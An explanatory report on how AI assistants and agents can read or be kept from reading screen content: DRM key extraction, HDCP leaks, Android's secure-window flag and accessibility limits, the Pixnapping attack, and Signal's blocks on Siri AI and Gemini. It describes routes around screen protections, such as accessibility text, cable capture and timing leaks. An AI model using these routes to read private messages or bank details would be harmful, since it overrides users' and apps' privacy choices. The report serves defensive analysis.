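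The lab also extracted the private keys that identify a Windows computer to the licence server. A program running anywhere can use these keys to pose as that computer and request licences. Revoking a stolen identity did not help much. Microsoft took two years to revoke one that the lab had taken from a television set-top box, and the lab then got its tool working again in under an hour by using an identity from Windows.

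Microsoft received the lab's full research package in November 2024. The lab stopped tracking Microsoft's fixes in March 2025, but it later tested a Windows 10 build from April 2026 and found one of the weaknesses unchanged.

These attacks steal the key and decrypt the film as a file, without capturing the screen. An agent would have little reason to use them to read a display, but they show how long ordinary software can protect a secret on a computer that the attacker controls. A messaging app that hid its decryption code instead of using protected hardware would have the same weakness.

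### Is there a software route around the hardware?

In a table comparing the window-exclusion flag with hardware DRM, IOActive says there is "no software path" for disabling hardware DRM. Elsewhere in the same article, it makes the weaker claim that code in the Windows kernel often cannot reach the protected picture.

Security Explorations found that software could easily turn off hardware protection on Windows. None of the streaming services it tested required that protection, so they still sent the film and the software attack worked. Microsoft documents a way for apps to choose software DRM, because some hardware cannot play every video format. It warns developers that a film is guaranteed hardware protection only if the licence sets a minimum level of 3000. The services could have prevented the attack by requiring that level, but they would have had to turn away customers whose computers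 lack the hardware or give them a poorer picture.

The hardware tier's credentials can also leak. In mid-2025 an account named "Widevineleak" published SL3000 certificates on GitHub, according to Red Hot Cyber's *PlayReady Certificate Leak Forces Microsoft to Step In to Protect Streaming* (2025). Microsoft had them taken down, and said in its notice that the material allowed people to pirate protected content. Nobody has publicly explained where the certificates came from. If they came with the matching private keys, as Microsoft's notice suggests, a program with no protected hardware could pose as a top-tier device and receive the keys to a 4K film, without the attacker having to break the hardware in anyone else's device.

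Finally, the trusted execution environment runs its own software, which has to accept requests from outside. *Qualcomm Trusted Application Emulation for Fuzzing Testing* (2025) examined the Widevine program that runs inside this environment on Qualcomm's phone chips. The program receives commands from the ordinary side of the phone and passes each to a function that handles it. The researchers wanted to test such programs by fuzzing, which means feeding them many odd inputs to see whether any cause a fault. A serious fault in one of those functions could let an attacker into the protected environment through software. The commands don't show that such a fault exists, but they do mean that the barrier is partly code, which can have bugs.

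The checks on that code are also less independent than the strict rules might suggest. Microsoft requires a documented security review of the chip and its protected software, but lets the supplier carry it out. The maker of the finished device then assesses its own product and does not have to show anyone the tests.

IOActive's claim therefore fairly describes the design's purpose but overstates what has happened in practice. If a service requires the top tier and the device works as designed, an agent, a malicious app and even a compromised driver should all get a black area. In the published failures described here, attackers turned off the hardware protection, impersonated a trusted device or chose a weaker device. None of them read frames out of protected memory.

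That does little to help the film industry, because every viewer gets the same film and a single leak is enough to spread it. But a login code exists on one customer's phone for a few minutes, and breaking into an old phone elsewhere does not reveal it. The same hardware might therefore protect a bank's customers better than it protects films.

### Re-recording from the cable

In September 2010 somebody posted the master key for HDCP online, and Intel, which developed the technology, confirmed that the key was real. It could authenticate a device to the protocol, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*. Anyone who has the master key can create keys for an unlicensed device. A player would then accept a recorder as a television and send it the film. Revoking the keys of individual pirate devices is little use because their makers can generate new ones.

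*Master HDCP Key Cracked* (Schneier on Security, 2010) quoted an assessment that the threat was unlicensed copying hardware rather than a program anyone could download, because HDCP needs custom hardware. Intel said it would rely on the law against such devices and that hundreds of licensees would keep using the system.

HDCP is still in use despite the leak. Microsoft now recommends that services require version 2.2, whose different key system does not depend on the leaked key. But Fora Soft's guide, updated in November 2026, still mentions version 1.4 alongside 2.2 in its discussion of Widevine L1's requirements. Version 1.4 belongs to the older family, so the leaked key may still be useful wherever a service accepts that version.

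The video cable carries ordinary windows without protection, including those hidden from screenshots. An agent running on a second computer could receive the video signal and send back mouse movements and keystrokes. It would see Signal, the banking window and the desktop as the user does, without any software installed on the first computer. HDCP would interfere only if something on the screen had requested it, which a chat window normally doesn't.

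Someone has to connect that cable, which rules out most malware and any cloud agent that works only through software on the user's device. It does not rule out an employer, a repair shop or a user who wants an agent to read their own screen. The built-in display on a phone or laptop has no convenient external cable, but most of these devices can also send their picture to another screen. A camera pointed at the screen needs no cable, and encryption cannot protect a picture once it is displayed.

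### Messages and bank details

The path from the decoder to the display would work for any picture, but getting a private message into it is difficult. A film arrives as encrypted video and goes straight into a protected decoder, but a message such as a login code starts as text in the app's own memory, where a compromised operating system can read it before it is turned into a picture.

A bank could avoid this by drawing an account balance on its own server and sending it to the phone as a short encrypted video. The phone would never hold the number as ordinary text, and an agent's screenshot would show a black area where the balance was. This would take a lot of infrastructure to protect one number, because the bank would need a licence server and a key management system, and customers would need top-tier devices. PlayReady's SL3000 level is available only to devices, so an app developer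 cannot obtain it for an app alone.

The problem would be worse for private conversations. Signal promises that its servers cannot read messages, so it could not draw them on those servers. It would need code inside the trusted execution environment of every phone model to decrypt and display them, and users would still have to type replies on a keyboard controlled by the ordinary operating system. Some of the necessary components are becoming easier to find. Linaro, an engineering company that works on software for Arm chips, reports that version 6.18 of Linux, the open-source core on which Android is built, added support for this kind of protected memory. The memory can hold the picture, but drawing a message in it would require separate software.

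Accessibility problems are harder to fix with better engineering. A blind customer's screen reader needs the balance as text, but a protected video contains only pixels. If the bank supplies the text separately, the text goes back through the accessibility interface that some agents and malware use. A magnifier that works by copying the screen would show a black rectangle instead of the balance. The bank might offer spoken output from inside the protected environment, but then it would have to build and maintain its own screen reader for every kind of device.

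Users also give up control over their own machines. They cannot take a screenshot of a payment to dispute it later, or of a threatening message to show the police. A film licence stored on a Windows computer can be tied to its graphics card. If the owner installs a new card, the player has to obtain the licence again. This is a small nuisance for a film, but it could be disastrous if the licence protected the only copy of an old conversation.

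### Trusted user interfaces

Some phones can do what a messaging app would need, but only for one small screen at a time. With a trusted user interface, the trusted execution environment takes over the display and the touch sensor, draws its own screen and reads the user's taps. Android cannot access the display or the sensor until the trusted environment has finished. Trustonic, which sells a trusted execution environment, says that malware in the main operating system cannot attack the interface. Its description appears on the site of GlobalPlatform, which publishes standards for these environments. The design is meant to provide this protection, but Trustonic also has a commercial interest in claiming that it does.

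Android Protected Confirmation, a Google feature built on this idea, is available on phones that run Android 9 or later and whose manufacturers support it. Suppose a customer wants to send Jordan 500 dollars. The bank's app passes a short sentence about the payment to the protected environment, which displays it and waits for the customer to approve or refuse. If the customer approves, the phone signs the sentence with a key that works only after such an approval. The bank checks the signature, confirms through attestation that the key has this restriction, and makes sure nobody is reusing an old approval.

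The Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation* says the result should be reliable even if an attacker controls Android's kernel. An agent that can tap any button in the bank's app should not be able to tap the confirmation button. The project's *Protected confirmation implementation* requires manufacturers to ensure that no component under Android's control can operate that button, and that the screen ignores all input for at least a second so the customer has time to react.

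Yet the feature does not promise to keep the sentence secret. Android Developers' *Android Protected Confirmation* warns developers not to use it for sensitive information that they wouldn't ordinarily show on the device. Manufacturers must keep the prompt off screen-sharing tools, so an agent that relies on those tools should not see it. But the bank's app writes the sentence in ordinary memory before handing it over, and anything that can read the app's memory can read it there. Protected Confirmation was designed to prove that a person agreed to a payment, not to hide its details. Stopping an agent from approving a transfer is arguably more urgent than stopping it from reading about one.

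Even this limited screen has many restrictions. It works only in portrait orientation, since a compromised phone could use rotation to mislead the customer about which button is which. No notification may appear over it, and an incoming call cancels it. The whole message must fit on the screen, with a limit of 6,144 bytes including hidden data. All the firmware involved must be trustworthy, including the code that drives the display panel. Because Android cannot read the screen, ordinary screen readers cannot either.

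Manufacturers had to write much of this themselves. Google's sample code includes an input method named NotSoSecureInput, which the Android Open Source Project says offers no security guarantees until a manufacturer connects it to secure hardware.

Few did, and Google appears to be retiring the feature. OmniROM's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, an independent Android project's copy of a change to Android's source code, lists high maintenance costs for manufacturers and low use by app developers as reasons. Each device needed its own display code inside the trusted execution environment, and manufacturers had no common version to share. The feature's status is somewhat unclear, because OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"* records that Google undid one such change as an "inadvertent partial deprecation", and the developer guide still describes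 the feature without a deprecation notice.

The deprecation notice points developers to signing keys that work only after the user has authenticated, for example with a fingerprint. According to the notice, these are less secure than a trusted user interface, though far more phones have them. The keys can stop an agent from approving a payment without the customer's fingerprint, but the payment details appear in an ordinary window, which the agent can read unless the app hides it.

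## Android's secure windows and the Pixnapping attack

An Android app can keep payment details out of screenshots by setting FLAG_SECURE, the secure-window flag, on the window that shows them. This takes a few lines of code and no protected hardware. Google's developer guide *Secure sensitive activities* suggests the flag for banking apps and password managers.

### What the flag blanks

Android's compositor enforces the flag. When an app sets the flag, the window manager, which tracks open windows, marks the window's surface as secure. The compositor still includes that surface in the image it sends to the phone's own screen, but leaves the window's area blank in images for any destination that Android does not class as secure.

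The window therefore does not appear in screenshots, recordings or remote-support sessions. It is also missing from the picture when the user casts the phone to an ordinary television or projector.

When the user leaves an app, Android may automatically save an image of its last screen to show in the app switcher. OWASP's *MASWE-0055*, an entry in a catalogue of mobile app weaknesses, warns that these images are saved in the phone's storage, where an attacker might access them. The secure-window flag makes the images blank. A separate setting blocks only the app-switcher image, so users can still take screenshots, but an agent can take them too.

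As on Windows, a developer can protect one part of an app and forget another. OWASP lists separate settings for some dialogs and for surfaces that an app draws independently of its main window, as video players often do. Google also acknowledges in its guide that the flag does not reliably stop overlay attacks, in which a malicious app draws something over the real one, such as a fake login form. Since Android 12, apps have been able to use a separate permission to keep other apps' overlays off their windows.

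Android's flag is harder to remove than the one on Windows, where code running under the user's account can often get inside Signal and turn off its protection. Android isolates apps from one another, so an ordinary app cannot do this to a bank's app. Users have no general setting to override the flag either, although developers can offer one in their app, as Signal does.

Taking this decision away from the user helps against fraud. Google notes that criminals often use legitimate screen-sharing apps, and Kaspersky's *Pixnapping vulnerability* describes scammers who use messaging apps to talk people into sharing their screens. Even if a victim agrees to share everything, any window the bank has flagged stays hidden. But customers who want an agent's help with the same banking app cannot override the flag, even if they fully understand the risk.

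### Consent and the platform key

For windows without the flag, the main safeguard is that an app needs a permission to capture the screen. Up to Android 9, phone makers could give this permission to privileged apps, which come preinstalled and have more access than apps the user downloads. These apps could record the screen without the user knowing.

According to Google's *Restricted screen reading*, Android 10 changed this by requiring a signature permission for silent capture. Android grants that permission only to software signed with the platform key, which the phone's maker uses to sign core parts of the operating system. Other apps, including privileged ones, must ask the user through a dialog that Android itself displays. The dialog describes how sensitive the captured data might be, and users can no longer tell Android to skip it next time.

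An independent developer's agent that captures the screen this way must therefore get the user's consent. According to Kaspersky, the app must also be visible and active, and Android hides one-time passwords and some other secrets when it detects that an app is capturing the screen.

The user has to answer the dialog before knowing what will appear on screen, such as a friend's message that arrives halfway through the task. Android automatically hides some of this unexpected content. The secure-window flag can hide other content, including the friend's message, but only if the messaging app uses it.

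Phone makers hold the platform key, which gives them permissions that app developers can't get. One of these, CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT, allows software to capture secure windows. A manufacturer could use it to let its own assistant read a banking window that appears blank to every downloaded app. The Doubao phone's assistant in China drew attention for its system-level permissions, and Google's Gemini can get screen context through Android's built-in support for assistants, without the recording dialog. A bank that sets the flag is trusting the company that signed the phone's software as well as Android's design.

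Malware can also get around the dialog if it gains enough privileges. ESET's *Silent takeover* describes TZRat, new Android malware that raises its own privileges and then streams the victim's screen without a notification or a request for consent. Bonk (2026), in *There's new Android malware out there that streams screens without consent*, reported on 1 December that the attack should not affect people in the United States. The dialog is still useful because most apps never gain such privileges, but it depends on the rest of Android's security.

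### Text that the flag leaves readable

An accessibility service reads a window through a description of its text and controls that the app supplies to Android, such as "Balance, 2,140 dollars" or "Send, button", rather than from the compositor's image. The secure-window flag applies only to the window's pixels, so it doesn't hide this description. An agent with both screen capture and accessibility access could therefore receive an image in which a banking window is blank and still read all the text in that window.

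This gap lets screen readers keep working in the bank's app, so Android has left it open and added separate controls on accessibility services. The Hacker News' *Android 17 Advanced Protection Locks Accessibility Services to Verified Accessibility Tools* (2026) lists the main controls, all of which apply in Android 17, the current version.

| Control | Who applies it | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
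| Marking part of a screen as sensitive | The app's developer | Reading or operating that part, unless the service has declared itself an accessibility tool |
| Limits on apps from outside official stores | Android | Turning on an accessibility service for such an app |
| In-call protection | Android | Granting accessibility access during a call with an unknown contact |
| Advanced Protection | The user or an employer | Accessibility access for any app that is not a verified accessibility tool |

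The sensitive marking is the closest equivalent to the secure-window flag, because the bank decides which parts of its app need protection. It also stops an unapproved service from pressing a marked button, so a bank could use it to keep an agent from reading a transfer's amount or confirming the transfer. Its weak point is that it relies on what the service declares about itself.

Advanced Protection should make a false declaration less useful, because in Android 17 it allows only verified accessibility tools (Lee, 2026, *6 ways Advanced Protection on Android keeps you safe*). Lee, who manages the product at Google, calls abuse of accessibility services a primary route for fraud and scams. Google built the mode mainly for people at unusual risk, such as journalists and elected officials, so most phones presumably do not have it on. Apps can check whether it is on, so a bank or messaging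 company could apply stricter settings only for these users.

Until recently the mode was nearly all-or-nothing, as Sharma and AssembleDebug (2026) described it in September in *Google may soon loosen one of Android's strongest security features*. In December, Google began releasing an update that makes it more flexible. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Android's strictest security mode gets a three-hour timeout*, users can now pause the mode for three hours, after which it turns back on automatically, and can choose individually whether to enable a few features, including intrusion logging and USB protection. The accessibility restriction is not one of them, so anyone who uses the mode still gets it.

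If the pause lifts the accessibility restriction along with the other protections, three hours would be enough time for an agent to finish a task, or for a scammer to exploit a victim persuaded to pause the mode. The ban on granting accessibility access during calls with unknown contacts should help against such scams, but a scammer could send instructions by text message instead.

The December update also blocks Developer options during calls, the menu containing the setting that lets a connected computer control the phone. OWASP lists USB tools that rely on this setting as another way to record the screen, and some experimental phone agents connect the same way.

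Employers can now turn on the standard protections through Android's management tools. A company could use this to keep accessibility-based agents off employees' work phones without listing each agent by name.

### The cost to disabled users

Ordinary screen readers work fairly well under these controls. A blind person can use a verified screen reader under Advanced Protection, and it can read parts of the screen that a bank has marked as sensitive. Signal's users had a worse choice on Windows, because the Windows flag could interfere with assistive software.

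People who rely on something other than a recognised accessibility tool may lose more. Someone with a tremor might use a general automation app to replace a long series of taps with one. If Google does not class that app as an accessibility tool, Advanced Protection removes its access, even though the person uses it because of a disability. Someone with poor eyesight may take a screenshot to enlarge it later or ask an AI service to describe it, and the secure-window flag prevents both. The in-call rule could also stop a helpline from helping a caller turn on a screen reader if the phone does not recognise the helpline's number.

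AI agents make it harder to define what counts as an accessibility tool. An agent that describes a banking app aloud and presses the buttons on request does much of what a screen reader does, and may do it better for someone who finds the app's layout confusing. But it might send everything it reads to a company's servers, whereas a conventional screen reader can work entirely on the phone. Android's rules sort apps mainly by purpose, but whether the text leaves the phone matters just as much to the bank and to a friend whose messages are on the screen.

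One option is to let an agent qualify as an accessibility tool only if it processes the text on the phone. This would better protect other people's messages but deny disabled users the most capable models, which usually run on remote servers.

### How Pixnapping got around the permissions

In October 2025, researchers from four American universities published Pixnapping, an attack in which a malicious app read other apps' windows without asking for any permission, taking a screenshot or using an accessibility service. The app measured how long the phone's graphics system took to do certain work. That time depended slightly on what another app was displaying, so the malicious app could infer the other app's pixels one at a time.

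Kaspersky lists the secure-window flag among the defences that Pixnapping bypasses. The flag controls what the compositor puts into a copy of the screen, and Pixnapping never requests a copy. The phone still has to process the real window to display it, and that work takes time whether or not the window is flagged. Restricting accessibility services would not help either, since the attack doesn't use them.

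The researchers tested five phones, the Pixel 6, 7, 8 and 9 and the Samsung Galaxy S25, running Android 13 to 16. iTnews reported in *"Pixnapping" vulnerability lets Android apps steal 2FA codes in 30 seconds* that they recovered data from Signal, Gmail and the payment app Venmo. They suspected that other Android phones were vulnerable too, because the attack relies on standard parts of the system.

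The Pixnapping researchers' hardest target was Google Authenticator, which displays six-digit login codes and replaces them every 30 seconds. They tried to steal 100 codes on each Pixel. *Hackers can steal 2FA codes and private messages from Android phones* quotes the results from their paper.

| Phone | Codes recovered in full | Average time per code |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 6 | 73% | 14.3 seconds |
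| Pixel 7 | 53% | 25.8 seconds |
| Pixel 8 | 29% | 24.9 seconds |
| Pixel 9 | 53% | 25.3 seconds |

In a video demonstration, the attack recovered a code in 22 seconds, while it was still valid. The attacker would have only a few seconds left to use it and would usually also need the victim's password. But malware could wait and try again with another code, so even the Pixel 8's 29% success rate is a serious weakness.

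The attack takes far longer on anything larger than a login code. Particle.news' *Researchers Unveil 'Pixnapping' Android Attack That Steals On‑Screen Data in Seconds* gives a rate of roughly 0.6 to 2.1 pixels per second. Copying a full 1,080 by 2,400 phone screen, about 2.6 million pixels, would take about two weeks at the highest rate and 50 days at the lowest. A login code is much easier to steal because the attacker knows it consists of six digits and only has to tell the digits apart.

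### The patches

The researchers told Google about the flaw in February 2025, and Google released a patch that September. The researchers soon found a way around it. Google then told The Hacker News (2025) that the patch was a partial fix and that another would follow in the December security bulletin. Google also said it had seen no evidence of anyone using the attack outside research.

It is difficult to confirm that the second patch arrived as promised. Google's December 2025 bulletin does not list the flaw's official number, CVE-2025-48561, even in the version revised in March 2026. The revision history lists several other fixes that Google withdrew, mostly because they were incomplete, but does not mention this one. The number is also missing from Google's December 2025 bulletin for Pixel phones and from its Android bulletins for March and April 2026.

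A further fix seems to exist. In late December 2025, an independent version of Android included one under the same CVE number, among patches that Google had scheduled for bulletins in the first half of 2026. But the flaw's official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-48561* (2025), cites only the September patch. Phone owners would have trouble telling from these notices whether their phones have the complete fix.

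The record gives the flaw a medium severity score of 5.5 out of 10. The attacker first has to get an app onto the phone, and that app can then read data but not change it. A bank or a messaging company may be concerned only about the data being read.

Even a complete Android patch may not remove the underlying cause. Pixnapping builds on GPU.zip, a known timing leak in graphics chips, and Kaspersky found no chip maker with plans to fix it. Android can block this way of exploiting the leak, but someone may find another.

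### Capture as a single permission

Riccardo Paccagnella, one of the researchers, said in ITPro's *This new Android attack could let hackers swipe 2FA codes* that the attack was "a fundamental violation of Android's security model". In that model, an app can read another app's screen only through a feature that Android controls, such as screen recording or an accessibility service, so Android can ask the user for consent or refuse. Pixnapping got the same information by drawing its own windows and opening other apps, which nearly every app can do. Android cannot put a useful permission on these actions without breaking many harmless apps.

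A single permission for screen capture cannot keep a login code private. Accessibility services already provided a simpler way around it, and Pixnapping adds one that nobody designed for reading the screen. Showing the code only when the user asks for it, as IOActive suggests for Windows apps, also helps against Pixnapping, because timing the graphics system reveals nothing about a code that the app has not yet drawn.

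Permissions are still useful because they stop apps that read the screen by ordinary means, as nearly all agents do. An agent takes several full screenshots during a routine task, but at Pixnapping's speed it would need days to recover even one. The attack also has to be written for a particular target and adjusted to the phone's hardware, which is much more work for an agent than asking for access.

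A criminal has more reason to use Pixnapping, because an app that asks for no permissions raises little suspicion. Kaspersky warns that an app using Pixnapping could do the same as SparkCat, malware that got into official app stores and searched the images on people's phones for valuable text. But a criminal could also disguise malware as an AI agent. Many users would then grant it accessibility access when asked, which would let it read their login codes as text.

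## Signal's attempt to block Siri AI and Gemini

Apple and Google have built their assistants into their own operating systems, so the assistants can read other apps without a flaw like Pixnapping or an accessibility permission. On 20 November 2026, Signal announced that its phone apps would try to keep Siri AI and Gemini out of users' chats, much as its Windows app had done with Recall the year before. Signal uses different methods on iPhones and Android phones, and has found none that works on Macs.

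### How Siri AI and Gemini read the screen

Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, in June. The beta followed on 14 September, according to iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta* (2026). Its onscreen awareness feature lets Siri answer questions about whatever the user is looking at. In Apple's example, someone gets a text about a potluck, asks Siri what to bring, then adds a recipe to the Notes app. Apple does not explain in its announcement whether Siri uses a screenshot, the app's text or both.

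Siri AI can also use the index behind Spotlight, Apple's search tool, to find things that are not on the screen, such as a hotel confirmation number in an old email. A third-party app appears in the index only if its developer has connected it to Spotlight. Onscreen awareness does not depend on the index, so Siri can read a chat on the screen even if the messaging app is not connected to Spotlight.

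Gemini used to capture the screen only when the user tapped a button. Google began letting it do so automatically in December 2025, according to Android Authority's *Gemini stops making you manually hit 'Ask about screen'* (2025). Gizbot reports that if a question seems to concern the screen, Gemini takes a screenshot in the background and uses it to write the answer. Google's *Use screen actions to chat with the Gemini mobile app* calls this feature Intelligent Screen Context and limits it to English. The feature has separate switches for text and screenshots, which suggests that Gemini can get the text separately from the image. Signal evidently expects its Android protection to block both, but Google's page does not confirm this.

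Both features respond when the user asks a question, whereas Recall saves the screen every few seconds. A chat is therefore most at risk when the user asks the assistant something while the chat is open. On a Mac, where several windows are often visible at once, a question about a web page might also expose a Signal window beside it.

### What leaves the device

Apple says in its privacy document for Apple Intelligence, the system behind Siri AI, that many tasks run entirely on the device. Harder ones may go to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for AI requests. Apple promises that these servers use the data only to answer the request, do not keep it, and do not let Apple see it. Apple may still record the size of a request, how long it took and which features the user needed.

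The document does not mention onscreen awareness. A user who asks Siri about a message cannot tell from the document whether the message will stay on the phone, and Siri does not show this while it answers, according to anoni.net's *iOS 27.2 的 Siri AI 排除 App 設定* (2026). Users can turn on a log of the requests their device sends to Private Cloud Compute, but the log could only show that a request went to the servers after it was sent.

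It is also unclear what Apple keeps from conversations with Siri. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, which dates from February 2026, before Siri AI, allows the company to keep transcripts of requests for up to two years. The new Siri app saves past conversations and syncs them across the user's devices through iCloud. If Siri summarises a Signal message that the sender has set to disappear, the summary could presumably outlast the message.

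Google's help page gives less detail. It says Gemini uploads what is on the screen when the user taps one of its suggestions. For the automatic feature, it does not distinguish what happens on the phone from what happens on Google's servers, and it refers readers to a general privacy page.

### Does a confidential cloud solve the problem?

Apple responds to such worries by saying that it built its servers so that nobody can look inside. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes the general approach, confidential computing, which uses a trusted execution environment in a data centre. The user's device sends a protected machine an encrypted request that only the code inside that machine can read. Before sending anything, the device can use remote attestation to check which code the machine is running, and outside auditors can compare the signed certificate with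 the published code.

If this all works, the company that runs the server cannot read the message. Someone could argue that Signal is stopping users from using a helpful assistant and taking their own screenshots, to prevent a leak that Apple has already prevented. This argument is fairly strong for Private Cloud Compute, because Apple invites outside experts to check its claims. An ordinary cloud agent offers much weaker protection if its provider keeps the screenshots it takes.

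WhatsApp offers some evidence of how well confidential computing works for private messages. Its owner, Meta, built a system that summarises users' encrypted messages inside protected servers, and hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine it before launch. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several vulnerabilities that undermined the system's privacy, all of which Meta has since fixed. These flaws show that even a well-funded company can get the details wrong. A certificate covers only what the hardware measures, and the auditors warn that anything left unmeasured can become a weakness.

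A cloud system can also change after experts have examined it. Apple has extended Private Cloud Compute to run on Google's cloud, according to 9to5Mac, and some features now display a prompt before sending data there. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* argued in June that until Apple let outsiders inspect this arrangement, people would have to rely largely on the company's assurances that it was secure.

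Critics also doubt that confidential computing can restrain the company that operates it. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg argues that the technology's promises are least reliable against a company as powerful as Meta, and that people who want AI in their chats should run it on their own devices. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, also consider AI on the device less worrying than AI on a server.

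Signal's objection would apply even if the servers had no flaws. Whittaker argues that confidential computing still lets the provider decide how much privacy users get, if any. Apple could change its rules on which requests go to the cloud, and Signal would have no say. Confidential computing limits who else can see a message after an assistant has read it, but it doesn't let Signal or its users stop the assistant from reading it. The objection therefore applies to assistants that store what they capture in a database on the phone as well as those that send it to a server.

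### Signal's protection on each system

| System | What Signal does | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| iOS 27 | Blocks screenshots by default | Screenshots of Signal, unless the user turns the block off |
| Android | Blocks screenshots after it detects an assistant asking to read the screen | Screenshots of Signal from then on, unless the user turns the block off |
| macOS | Has no block | Nothing, but the chats stay exposed unless the user changes Siri's settings |

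On the iPhone, the block covers the chats and the small preview in the app switcher. Anoni.net's *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026), which draws on Signal's published code, calls the setting Block Siri AI. Despite its name, the setting also stops the user from taking screenshots. Someone who wants to save an address or keep evidence of a threat has to turn the protection off and remember to turn it on again. However, most people only have to update the app to be protected, as Klosowski (2026) points out in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*.

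On Android, Signal does not block screenshots by default but waits for an assistant to ask for the screen. Phone makers ship their own versions of Android, and on many of them (though not on Google's Pixel phones) Signal cannot reliably detect a user's attempt to take a screenshot while screenshots are off. Signal could not then explain why nothing had happened, and users might think that the app or the phone was broken. Some press reports implied that Signal would treat Android the same way as Apple's systems. Smalley (2026), for example, wrote in *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems* that the app would stop screenshots by default on both.

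When Signal detects a request from an assistant, it turns on Screen security, its older setting for blocking screenshots with Android's secure-window flag. A prompt lets the user turn the setting off. According to anoni.net's reading of the code, the prompt then does not return for 90 days. A user who turns Screen security off to take one screenshot might leave their chats exposed for months.

With this method, Android users who never use an assistant can still take screenshots. But it works only on phones where Signal can detect the request, and only if Signal reacts before the assistant receives the screen image. Users who don't want to rely on detection can turn on Screen security themselves.

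Signal found no function on the Mac that reliably blocks screenshots. macOS lets an app block continuous screen recording, but most agents take single screenshots. Windows has a suitable function, so Signal can protect its users from Microsoft's AI features more easily than from Apple's on a Mac. Signal's only advice to Mac users is to exclude the app in Siri's settings.

The gap on the Mac matters most in the European Union. Apple does not offer Siri AI on iPhones or iPads there, but in June it promised to bring it to Macs. A Signal user in Germany may therefore have Siri AI only on their Mac, where Signal cannot block it. The iPhone block presumably still stops that user from taking screenshots in Signal, even though their iPhone does not have Siri AI.

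### Excluded Apps and Gemini's switches

When Siri AI launched in September, iPhone users had few ways to limit it. Klosowski (2026) explained in *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* that Apple had merged Siri with Spotlight, so a user who pulled down the screen to search for a contact also called up Siri. To keep Siri out of an app, users had to change several settings or turn Siri AI off. They could stop an app's content from appearing in search, but neither they nor the app's developer could block onscreen awareness for that app.

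Apple changed this in iOS 27.2. Its release notes of 26 October list a new setting called Excluded Apps, according to anoni.net's *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026). The setting gives users one list for choosing which apps Siri, Search and suggestions may not read, and it replaced the older App Access controls (MacRumors' *Prevent Siri and Search From Accessing Specific iPhone Apps* (2026)). Onscreen awareness also stops working in an excluded app. macOS 27 has the same setting.

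Exclusion also removes some useful functions. Siri can no longer read messages from an excluded app aloud or reply to them, which could inconvenience drivers. Users also cannot ask Siri about anything on that app's screen. A single list covers Siri, Search and suggestions, so users apparently cannot hide an app from Siri while keeping it in ordinary phone search. The EFF takes the lost functions as a sign that the setting works.

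Excluded Apps is more precise than Signal's block because users can still take their own screenshots of an excluded app. However, it covers only Apple's own features, while Signal's block also stops other software that takes screenshots, so an iPhone user may want both.

The same update gave Siri AI access to photos attached to messages, the names of people invited to calendar events, voicemail, and the browsing history and reading list in Apple's Safari browser. It can also remember earlier conversations. This makes exclusion more useful than it would have been in September, though people who never open the settings menu just get an assistant with wider access.

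Google offers nothing equivalent for the screen. The switches for Gemini's screen context apply to every app at once, so a user who wants help with web pages cannot block Gemini's screen access only in Signal. Even with both switches off, the user can still send Gemini the screen by hand with the "Ask about…" button. The controls can also be hard to find. Google's help page lists two switches, "Use text from screen" and "Use screenshot", but anoni.net's account of the EFF's October advice mentions a single option called "Use screen and app data".

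Gemini's Connected Apps setting lets users choose which apps Gemini may take data from directly. The EFF likes that people have to opt in but finds the menus unintuitive. Signal does not support the feature, so Gemini cannot fetch Signal messages this way, but this does not stop Gemini from reading a Signal chat on the screen.

### Notifications and files

Signal often displays a new message in a notification before the user opens the app. Gemini can read notifications if the user has turned on a feature called Device Assistance. Basic tasks such as setting a timer also require this feature, so the EFF suspects that most people have it on. Gemini could therefore read a message even if Signal blocks screenshots of the chat.

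Users can prevent AI assistants from reading messages through notifications by setting Signal to omit names and message text, but they then have to open the app to see who wrote. Apple's February document lists messages and notifications among the information Siri uses locally on iPhones to make suggestions. It is unclear whether excluding an app also keeps Siri from reading its notifications.

The risk from files is less certain, since Whittaker raises it as a possibility, not as something Siri AI or Gemini is known to do. Files that users have moved out of Signal are probably the most exposed. If someone saves a picture from a chat to the phone's photo library, Siri AI can search the copy, and excluding Signal presumably doesn't hide it.

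### Why one person cannot protect a group chat

Every member of a Signal group has a copy of each message, so a member who blocks screenshots, excludes Signal and hides notifications protects only their own copies. An assistant may still be able to read the conversation if another member has turned the protection off, uses a Mac, or has an Android phone on which Signal cannot detect the assistant. Some members with a well-protected iPhone will also have linked a Mac, which holds a second copy of the chat and on which Signal cannot block screenshots.

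The risk that an assistant can read a group chat grows quickly with the size of the group. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant could read chats on the devices of one Signal user in twenty. A group of 20 randomly chosen users would include at least one such user 64% of the time, and a group of 50 would do so 92% of the time. *Wie KI-Assistenten verschlüsselte Messenger unsicher machen* (Reuter, 2026) concludes that once assistants read along, nobody can guarantee that a chat is private.

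The EFF wants operating-system AI to stay out of encrypted conversations unless the user opts in. This would stop a user's own assistant from reading their conversations without permission, but the assistants of other participants who opt in could still read them.

### What Signal and the EFF want

Signal wants operating-system companies to let developers opt an app out of all AI access without damaging the app's ordinary functions. It is asking for this because it can currently stop an assistant from reading a chat only by stopping its own users from taking screenshots. Signal also wants the companies to publish how their agents obtain and process data. Whittaker adds that developers need tools against agents from other companies, such as Meta's Muse.

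The EFF's Encrypt It Already campaign has focused on giving users control. Earlier in 2026, it asked for a simple way to "tell the operating system's AI to not access an app", even at the cost of some features. In Klosowski (2026), *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*, the EFF credited Apple with granting this request. The EFF also wants Apple to offer a setting that keeps all AI processing on the device, as Samsung does, and Google to let users block screen context and notification access for each app.

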